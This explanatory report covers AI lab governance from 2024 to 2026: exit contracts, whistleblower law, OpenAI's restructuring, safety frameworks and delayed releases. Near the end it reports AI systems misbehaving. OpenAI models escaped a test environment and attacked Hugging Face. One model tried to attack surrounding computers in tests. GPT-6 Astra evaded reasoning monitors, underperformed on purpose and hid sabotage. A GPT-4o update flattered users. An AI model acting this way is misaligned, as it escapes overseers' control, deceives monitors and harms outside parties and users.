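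The pledge was voluntary, so OpenAI could have abandoned it even if its terms had been clear. But clear terms would have made it harder to do so quietly, and they would have strengthened Leike's position while he still worked there. He could have threatened to resign unless the next quarter's computing power arrived, and everyone involved would have known whether OpenAI had met his demand.

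## Former staff turn to the public, lawmakers and attorneys general, 2024 to 2026

Leike was unusual in publicly explaining why he left OpenAI. On the day he did so, 17 May 2024, *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) revealed a contract that had helped to keep other former employees quiet. OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, which forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives and which they would break even by telling someone that it existed.

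OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements by threatening their equity, the ownership stakes that make up much of an employee's pay at a young technology company. Equity "vests" in stages, and employees normally regard vested equity as permanently theirs. OpenAI's documents let it cancel even vested equity if a departing employee did not sign within 60 days, so those who signed got nothing in return except what they had already earned. According to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the company had used such agreements since at least 2017, and anyone who signed became personally liable, without limit, for later harm to its finances or reputation.

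In a follow-up article, Vox described two cases in which the exit papers expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One former employee got legal advice and declined to sign. OpenAI then changed its threat and told him it would exclude him from future "tender offers", the organised events at which staff could sell their equity. OpenAI's shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so without these sales his stake might have been worth little to him for years.

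From 2017 to 2024, people who left OpenAI in frustration therefore had a strong financial reason to say nothing.

### Kokotajlo's refusal and OpenAI's retreat

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years at OpenAI working on governance and forecasting. In 2023 he told Altman that the company should "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. Altman claimed to agree but little changed, according to a New York Times report quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the exit agreement. He stood to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth and that news outlets valued at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers.

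He wanted to be free to criticise OpenAI later and had not set out to change the policy. He wrote that he was "a bit scared of media attention". On 11 May he confirmed that he had given up the equity in an online comment, which spread widely. Piper's article appeared six days later and cited him, though she has not said whether his comment prompted her reporting.

OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication. The next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was "genuinely embarrassed" and had not known about the provision. His claim not to have known became hard to believe on 22 May, when Vox published documents showing that he had signed papers in April 2023 that gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel former employees' equity or block them from selling it.

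On 23 May OpenAI promised former employees that it would not cancel their equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released most former staff from their agreements. The exceptions were people whose agreements also barred OpenAI from criticising them.

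Within six days, OpenAI had thus abandoned a policy that was at least five years old. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed the problem about a month earlier, around the time Kokotajlo was refusing to sign. Executives had announced no change in that month, and the timing leaves little doubt that the article forced them to act when they did. Because Kwon's team already knew of the problem, executives may have intended to change the provision anyway.

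OpenAI also lost little by backing down. It said it had never cancelled anyone's equity, so it was giving up only the threat to do so, and keeping that threat would have angered employees it still needed. They would face the same papers when they left, and Vox's sources described a "firestorm" inside the company. Owning shares had given employees a reason to demand Altman's return in November 2023, and six months later it gave them a reason to object to one of his policies.

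More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, but AIWI counted only five who had publicly confirmed that OpenAI had released them. Anthropic also had non-disparagement terms in its standard severance agreements. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, wrote in July 2024 that Anthropic had been removing these terms since 1 June and would not enforce the old ones.

### The dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner

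OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on the Superalignment team, in the same month Kokotajlo resigned. In a podcast interview that thezvi summarised, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to stop spies, especially Chinese ones, from stealing its models and research secrets. He shared the memo with the board after what he called a major security incident. By his account, the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so and told him that his concern about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

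Investigators later asked him about his views on security and his team's loyalty to the company. They also asked what he had done in November 2023, when he was among the few employees who did not sign the letter calling for Altman's return. OpenAI then fired him for leaking information, citing planning notes he had sent to outside researchers six months earlier, after removing what he considered confidential. He said the company objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, a timetable he regarded as already public. He also said OpenAI told him that he was fired rather than just warned because of the security memo.

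OpenAI told the New York Times in July 2024 that his security concerns had not led to his departure. It also rejected his description of its security, and said it had dealt with the incident and informed the board before he joined. This conflicts with his account of sending the board a memo in response to an incident, unless the two sides mean different incidents.

Neither side has published the records that could settle the matter. Aschenbrenner does not deny sharing the notes, but a company can selectively enforce a real rule against someone who has annoyed its managers. If his account is right, OpenAI fired him partly for telling its directors about a danger they were responsible for overseeing. This would be worse for insiders than the exit contracts, because it would discourage people from speaking up even inside the company.

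OpenAI dismissed him shortly before nearly $1 million in equity was due to vest. It offered him the equity if he signed the exit papers, but he refused. Unlike Kokotajlo's equity, his had not yet vested, so the offer was closer to an ordinary severance deal.

### The right-to-warn letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published the letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Kokotajlo helped organise it with Daniel Ziegler, who had left OpenAI in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, had approached Kokotajlo after the first Vox article and represented the group without charge. Three of the field's best-known researchers, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter.

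Eleven of the signers came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, and the letter said some of them feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. He wrote that he had no particular warning about his employer but wanted to make clear that the demands applied to every company. He still leads a research team at Google DeepMind, so signing does not seem to have harmed his position. He also took less risk than someone with a complaint would have.

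The signers asked companies to commit to four principles:

1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. They would set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would support open criticism, and let staff raise concerns in public as long as they protected trade secrets.
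4. They would not retaliate against people who made confidential information about risks public after other processes had failed.

The signers wanted these promises because the law gave them little protection. Most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and much of what the signers feared was legal. Suppose an engineer finds that a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and her managers decide to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, she has no violation to report, and her confidentiality agreement still applies.

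Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that the United States has no single law for whistleblowers. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger, but it protects private employees mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most states protect only reports of legal violations, though New York is an exception.

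The fourth principle was the most disputed. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that AI companies needed some protection for whistleblowers. But he thought it "obviously crazy" to let safety staff disclose confidential information on their own judgement, because some of it could be dangerous. He also feared this would end a useful understanding that let staff discuss even human extinction in public as long as they kept company secrets.

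Achiam preferred a narrower right to discuss risks without revealing confidential material. That would protect someone with a general worry, but not the engineer in the example, whose evidence is a confidential test result. The signers had tried to limit the danger by accepting that, once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Thezvi thought the fourth principle was a lot to ask of companies and might not be a good idea, but pointed out that Aschenbrenner had gone to the board and lost his job. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether staff have a private way to raise concerns that they can trust.

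### What the companies accepted

No company is known to have adopted all four principles. OpenAI and Anthropic largely met the first, but both had started making changes before the letter appeared, OpenAI on 23 May and Anthropic on 1 June. Press exposure of OpenAI's contracts explains those changes better than the letter.

OpenAI responded to the letter by citing its safety record and an anonymous hotline it had opened in April. A company hotline falls short of the second principle because the signers wanted a route to regulators and an independent body, with anonymity that staff could verify. Google declined to comment.

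The letter may have had more effect on the third. In October 2024 OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. OpenAI said it had long had such a policy, so publication only let outsiders read it. AIWI read it and found that the promise not to retaliate might not be legally binding. It also found no clear separation between the people who would handle a complaint and the company's lawyers, personnel managers and executives.

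None of the companies is known to have accepted the fourth principle. Anthropic may have come closest by stating explicitly that its confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. A January 2026 index by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic 10 points out of 10 for this and gave OpenAI and Google 7 each. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored zero because they had disclosed no such protection. The scores measure companies' public promises, which are hard to test until someone relies on them.

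Even then, the facts may stay unclear. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies discriminating. Outsiders can't tell who is right without access to the company's records.

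### From the letter to the law

Voluntary promises can also lapse when managers change, so several of the signers turned to regulators and legislators. William Saunders, who had worked on Superalignment, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that AI companies needed stronger oversight and their staff needed better protection. Four legal routes have since become important, and two of them now offer protection written with AI in mind.

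| Route | Status | Whom or what it protects | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Filed in July 2024 | Existing right to report possible violations to the SEC | No public outcome |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Some employees who report catastrophic dangers or breaches of the act | None publicly known |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not passed as of August 2026 | Staff and contractors who report serious dangers, security lapses or breaches of federal law | None, as it is not in force |
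| EU reporting channel | Open since November 2025 | People who report breaches of the EU's AI Act | None publicly known; reports are confidential |

In the SEC complaint, OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company's agreements illegally discouraged staff from warning regulators. An SEC rule bars private as well as listed companies from obstructing people who want to report to the agency. The SEC has not announced any action on the complaint, but the complaint helped draw the attention of Congress. Five senators cited it that July in the same letter that asked Altman about the promised computing power. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, sent his own letter in August, asking how many employees had sought permission to talk to federal authorities.

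California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, comes closest to what the signers wanted from the law. It protects covered employees who reasonably believe the danger exists, and they can ask a court to stop retaliation while their case continues. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company must prove it would have done the same anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting process, which is part of the second principle.

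But the law protects warnings about a danger only if the risk is "catastrophic", meaning it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. An employee who feared that a model would help someone attack a hospital's computers and kill twenty patients might have no protection, unless the developer had also broken the law. According to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), late amendments narrowed who was eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The final version covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so it excludes an ordinary engineer who notices a danger. Starting in 2027, the state's attorney general must publish yearly summaries of the reports received, which may provide some evidence of whether employees use the law.

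**The federal bill** is broader. Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate that May, with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. This would close much of the gap the signers had identified, because the danger need not be illegal or catastrophic. The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. Anyone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A successful claimant would get the job back, twice the lost pay with interest, and legal costs.

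The bill might help in a case like Aschenbrenner's. His memo warning that spies could steal OpenAI's models plainly concerns the kind of security lapse the bill describes. If he could show that the memo contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway. But the bill protects only reports to supervisors, to others "working for the employer" who can act, and to regulators and Congress. Lawyers could argue over whether an outside director works for the company, and sharing notes with outside researchers would not be protected.

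The bill would not protect people who go to the press. AIWI describes it as making restrictive agreements unenforceable, but the text only stops contracts from taking away the rights that the bill itself creates. A company could not punish Kokotajlo for reporting a danger to Congress, but it could perhaps still hold him to a promise never to criticise it in a newspaper. He had given up his equity to stay free to make that kind of criticism.

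A year after the bill's introduction, BillTrack50 listed no Senate action beyond sending it to a committee, and Bill Sponsor's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) showed no progress on the House version. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress nearly always passes that bill, so Sayidali and colleagues called the amendment the proposal's best chance of reaching a vote. Three broader bills on frontier AI were also pending in December 2026. According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), none of them would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 could stay in force if one passed.

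**The EU's channel** lets people who work with AI developers report suspected breaches of the AI Act anonymously to the European Commission's AI Office. From August 2026, an existing EU whistleblower law also protects people who make these reports from retaliation. Like older American laws, it covers only reports of suspected breaches. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk may itself be a breach. The protection is less useful to the many staff of American developers who work in the United States.

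The letter's influence on these measures varied. The EU had adopted its whistleblower law in 2019 and settled the relevant part of the AI Act before the letter appeared in June 2024. In California, the legislature was already considering SB 1047, an earlier AI safety bill with its own whistleblower provisions. Newsom vetoed it that September, then asked a group of experts to advise him. The group referred to the right-to-warn signers in its report, and SB 53 drew on that report. The letter therefore probably strengthened a proposal that legislators already had.

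The June 2024 letter seems to have mattered most to the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* links the bill to OpenAI's alleged use of restrictive agreements, which Grassley had written to Altman about, and 22 groups cited the letter's signers when they backed the bill. It is hard to separate the letter's effect from that of the scandal over the contracts a few weeks earlier. Together they gave legislators a concrete example of a problem that had been mostly theoretical, but no federal law has followed yet.

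### The fight over OpenAI's structure

Some of the same people also tried to influence who would control OpenAI. In December 2024 the company announced it would turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. The nonprofit would hold shares but give up control, including the power to fire the chief executive, which its board had used in November 2023.

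OpenAI needed a new structure because investors had made part of their funding conditional on one. But the attorneys general of Delaware, where the nonprofit was incorporated, and California, where it was based, had a duty to see that it used its assets for its charitable purpose, and both were already examining the plan. Elon Musk was suing to stop it. In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the change before trial but offered an early trial date.

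On 11 April 2025, Lessig asked the judge to consider a brief from twelve former employees, who accused OpenAI of betraying the mission that had attracted them to it (Fortune, 2025). One of the twelve, Todor Markov, wrote in an added declaration that Altman was "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about Altman's part in the exit contracts. Markov worked by then for Anthropic, a competitor, which gave OpenAI a reason to discount his opinion. But the documents with Altman's signature supported his complaint, and the contracts had become evidence in an argument over how much oversight Altman needed.

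Later that month, former OpenAI employees joined academics and nonprofit leaders in an open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, to the two attorneys general, who could stop the plan without waiting for a trial. They argued that nonprofit control existed to put the mission ahead of profit, and that no payment to the nonprofit could make up for losing that control. Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, led the effort.

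On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, though the business would still become a public benefit corporation. Bret Taylor, the chairman, said the board made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the two attorneys general. Hedley welcomed the news but asked whether OpenAI's commercial aims would remain legally subordinate to its mission, and who would own the technology.

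The attorneys general did not oppose the final terms, which OpenAI put into effect in October 2025:

- The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, and may not weigh shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require the company to reduce risks, and can stop it from releasing a model.
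- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, must not sit on the company's board.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of significant changes to these arrangements.

Musk's case did not change these terms. He had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, and he wanted Altman and Brockman removed and the for-profit company dismantled. He also wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to give the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Ruwitch (2026) reported. In May 2026 nine jurors took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge accepted it the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She said so much evidence supported the jury's finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case "on the spot". Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality"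 and announced an appeal, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

### Who saved the nonprofit's control

The attorneys general probably did most to keep the nonprofit in control. OpenAI credited them, and they could have taken the company to court and delayed a change that billions of dollars depended on. Musk added money, lawyers and the threat of a trial. But he owned a competing AI company and had tried to buy the nonprofit's assets, so OpenAI could portray his suit as an attempt to slow down a rival. A coalition of California charities had also been pressing the state's attorney general since January, months before the former employees filed their brief.

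Former staff had no formal power, and they got involved late. OpenAI changed its plan within two weeks of *Not For Private Gain*, but its talks with the attorneys general had probably started well before then. Former staff could describe first-hand how OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit them, and most had less to gain than Musk. This may have made it politically easier for the attorneys general to insist that the nonprofit keep control, though neither has said so. In the dispute over exit contracts, by contrast, one employee's refusal and one reporter's work explain most of the outcome.

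Campaigners kept using former employees' accounts after OpenAI's May announcement. Nolan (2025) reported that in June 2025 two watchdog groups published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of insider accounts, legal documents and press reports, and called for stronger accountability. The final terms were more specific about safety than the May announcement, but the officials' private negotiations could explain this just as well as public pressure could.

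Critics say that the nonprofit still lost a great deal. Under the 2019 structure, OpenAI capped investors' profits, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their money, and the nonprofit was to receive everything above the caps. The new structure removed the caps and instead gave the foundation about 26% of the company, then worth roughly $130 billion. That made it one of the richest charities in the world, but if OpenAI earns the enormous sums its founders thought possible, most of the money will go to other shareholders. Altman argued that caps had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but no longer did with many competitors.

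The critics also worry that the foundation will not use its control. When the new structure took effect, the two boards had almost the same members, so the company's directors were largely supervising themselves. Those directors must consider only the mission on matters of safety and security, but they may weigh profit against it on other matters, which only partly answers Hedley's question about commercial aims. The committee's right to stop a release is a stronger safeguard on paper than anything the former employees won from OpenAI directly, but it works only if directors learn of a danger in time and are willing to act.

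## Release decisions under written safety policies, 2024 to 2026

Managers usually judge how dangerous a model is before any director hears about it. At OpenAI and Anthropic, they follow written policies that list the dangers to test for and the protections a dangerous model needs. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December. Both policies are voluntary. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but the two companies handle legal requirements in separate documents, such as OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*.

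A written policy can help an insider turn a general worry into a specific objection. The insider can point to a threshold a model has crossed or a test nobody has run. How much this helps depends on who makes the decision and how easily they can rewrite the policy.

### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. It deals only with severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws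 in many well-protected computer systems without human help.

Before a launch, staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, since refusals could hide what it can do. They report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which judges whether the model has crossed the High or Critical threshold. The group can also ask for slower and more expensive evidence, such as laboratory studies or attacks by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, staff write a second report on safeguards, such as training the model to refuse, monitoring its users or giving access only to trusted customers. The group then recommends a launch, further tests or stronger protections. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before launch, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

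Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release. OpenAI's leaders appoint the members of its Safety Advisory Group to one-year terms. They can also decide without the group's participation, so the group cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision afterwards.

### How Anthropic decides

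Anthropic's policy originally used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. A model that could significantly help someone make a biological weapon needed level 3 protections, including better defences against theft and misuse. The company has since replaced most of this system. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for AI that could sabotage the organisations that rely on it, and one for AI that can automate research.

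Anthropic assesses these dangers mainly in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. It doesn't write a full report for each launch, but it must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. Internal experts draft the report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees how the policy is carried out, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may do next. In August 2026, Anthropic concluded in a 186-page report that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

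Anthropic's directors and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the directors and has no financial stake in the company, normally see the report after the decision. Both must approve it in advance only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. Requiring their approval in that case is sensible, because a company competing with others will often find the argument attractive.

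### Whether a safety team can block a launch

No safety team at either company has a guaranteed right to block a launch. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer comes closest, because the job includes approving relevant decisions about development and release. The policy has no rule for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Jared Kaplan, who took the job in 2024, is one of Anthropic's founders, which makes him harder to sideline than an ordinary employee but also gives him more to lose if the company falls behind.

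At OpenAI, only the directors can overrule the chief executive, Sam Altman. Engadget's *OpenAI's new safety board has more power and no Sam Altman* reported that Altman left the board's safety committee in September 2024 and that Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chairman. Kolter told Fortune (2025) that the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Citing confidentiality, he would not say whether it had ever done so. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the committee, OpenAI's strongest formal safeguard, has ever changed a release.

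Both policies give ordinary staff information they could use to object. OpenAI's employees can request a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendations. Anthropic must show complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and lightly redacted ones to most other staff. Until July 2026 it had to show most staff the complete version, but it dropped that requirement because it decided some of the information was too sensitive. Anthropic's staff can also report a breach of the policy anonymously and choose a recipient who does not answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

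### What happened to the promise to pause

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 policy, as quoted by PC Gamer, that its safety levels would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or release models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protections.

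By then Anthropic had already loosened some details of its policy. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because frequent deadlines had left too little time for thorough testing. It also replaced tests fixed in advance with an overall judgement of the evidence. In May 2025 it stopped requiring level 3 security to protect models from theft by sophisticated insiders, arguing that the few employees who could steal a model barely affected the risk. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, its first model under level 3. Each change had a plausible reason, but Anthropic changed the security standard just before it had to meet it, which invites suspicion.

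Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to pause in February 2026. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The current policy promises a delay in two situations, both involving models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at a comparable cost, or that dramatically speed up AI progress:

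- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained those risks, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when pausing would set the company back most and insiders would most need a rule to cite. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. But any company can do that without a policy, and the old policy was valuable because it limited when Anthropic could choose not to pause.

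Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and that some concluded such commitments were worthless. In Anthropic's defence, it announced the change before it faced a situation in which the old promise would have forced it to stop. Since February 2026, an employee who wants a pause has had to argue that continuing is unwise, and can no longer argue that it would break a promise.

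Some revisions strengthened the policy. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval of the reviewers. The reports must also cover the riskiest models that Anthropic uses only internally.

OpenAI's April 2025 revision also kept some constraints and loosened others. The company still had to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it could relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the competitor. Goldman and Kahn (2025) noted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had also stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk.

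### Launches that went ahead despite doubts

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that could hold spoken conversations, on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In July the Washington Post reported that safety staff had compressed their tests for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet the launch date. OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," one employee told the newspaper. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

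OpenAI had done other testing over a longer period. It reported in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to successive versions for several months. The complaint concerned the final tests under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI was using for the first time on a major launch. Those tests found no danger serious enough to stop the release, and no catastrophe followed. But when a company sets a launch date before it has the results, staff who find something worrying must argue for cancelling a launch that everyone else expects.

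In April 2025 some of OpenAI's testers told the company that the behaviour of an updated GPT-4o felt slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its standard tests looked good, and users in a trial liked the new version. It released the update on 25 April. Users soon found that the model praised bad ideas and encouraged their anger and doubts, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. It later called the launch the wrong decision and promised to block future launches over problems of this kind, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions.

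The testers had warned of a real problem, but it took three days of public complaints to change OpenAI's decision. They could not have relied on the Preparedness Framework, because flattery falls far short of its definition of severe harm. OpenAI could also easily reverse this decision by restoring the previous version, but doing that would not undo the harm if a model had already helped someone build a weapon.

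### Five delays, and who wanted them

| Model | Length of delay | Stated reason | What changed before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | About a week or less | Staff feared it could help people make biological weapons | More rigorous tests, which found less danger than feared |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, July 2025 | About three weeks | More safety tests before a release nobody could undo | Tests of versions that OpenAI had made more dangerous on purpose |
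| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Open-ended | It could find critical flaws in widely used software | About forty organisations got access, to find and fix flaws |
| GPT-6 Astra, August 2026 | Several weeks | Possible Critical ability to carry out cyberattacks | Stronger refusals, more monitoring and limits on advanced cyber work |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, from November 2026 | Until misuse filters improve | The filters were not good enough | No general release yet |

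The release of **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** is the clearest case of insiders winning a delay. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in 2025 that senior members of Anthropic's safety team messaged Dario Amodei a few days before the planned release. The company's testers were at a security conference in Santa Cruz, so they worked from a hotel room with outside biosecurity experts. They offered to go without sleep and finish in 72 hours, but Amodei told them they would not do a good job that way and should take longer. After almost a week, they concluded that the model was below the threshold, and Anthropic released it slightly late.

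Amodei called the delay "painful". Anthropic was racing its competitors and closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion, so waiting had no obvious commercial benefit. The safety staff gave the warning but offered to keep to the schedule, and Amodei chose the longer delay. Anthropic had also hired at least half a dozen prominent researchers from OpenAI, some of whom had criticised OpenAI for retreating from its safety commitments. Anthropic might have lost their trust if it had ignored a warning about biological weapons. Much of the story comes from Amodei, who benefits from it, and it is evidence only that insiders could get a delay of about a week.

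**OpenAI's open-weight model** would be available for anyone to download, change and run without the company's permission. OpenAI first moved the release from June to later in the summer, saying its researchers had made an unexpected advance. On 11 July 2025, days before the new date, Altman postponed it again because OpenAI wanted to run more safety tests and review high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it.

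When OpenAI released the model on 5 August, it reported that staff had retrained it for biological and cyber tasks to learn how dangerous a hostile user could make it. The Safety Advisory Group concluded that even these versions did not reach High capability. The extra caution was reasonable for a release that nobody could undo, but OpenAI did not say who had asked for it. On the day of the postponement, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a strong open-weight model, Kimi K2. OpenAI may have welcomed time to compare the two models, though there is no direct evidence that this affected its decision.

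Anthropic released **Claude Mythos Preview** only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a model as good at finding flaws. It said it did not plan to make this version generally available. The Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks. No employee is publicly known to have pressed for the restriction. The limited release suited the business in some ways, because running a large model for the general public takes a lot of scarce computing power, and limiting access strengthened Anthropic's ties with important customers.

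**GPT-6 Astra** was the first real test of OpenAI's rule on Critical models. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. A few weeks earlier, other OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers.

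On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations two days later, with paying customers to follow within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities.

Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding computers instead of solving their assigned task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests that imitated the original conditions, and Astra never did. It is unclear how much the extra weeks improved Astra, because these figures compare two different models and OpenAI did not publish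 results for Astra from before and after the delay.

Astra was also harder to supervise in one respect. OpenAI's monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling this reasoning. When testers told it to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately do badly in tests without getting caught, and it sometimes hid sabotage. OpenAI launched it anyway, arguing that in most tests it was less likely to misbehave in the first place.

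OpenAI named no employee who had demanded the delay. The written framework probably mattered, because it had committed the company in advance to treating Critical models differently. But executives decided for themselves what would satisfy it. They continued some smaller-scale training under stricter controls, and in August they announced they would revise the framework. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI also had a business reason to avoid releasing a model that was better at hacking too soon. Mia Glaese, who led OpenAI's safety work, said the company was "very far from everything running back to normal", in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

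### Why an unreleased model may still be in use

A company that postpones a release usually still has a working model, which its staff can use to write code, run experiments, do mathematics or help train the next model. The delay therefore does not necessarily slow the company's research. It may even help, because computing power that would have served customers is free for other work.

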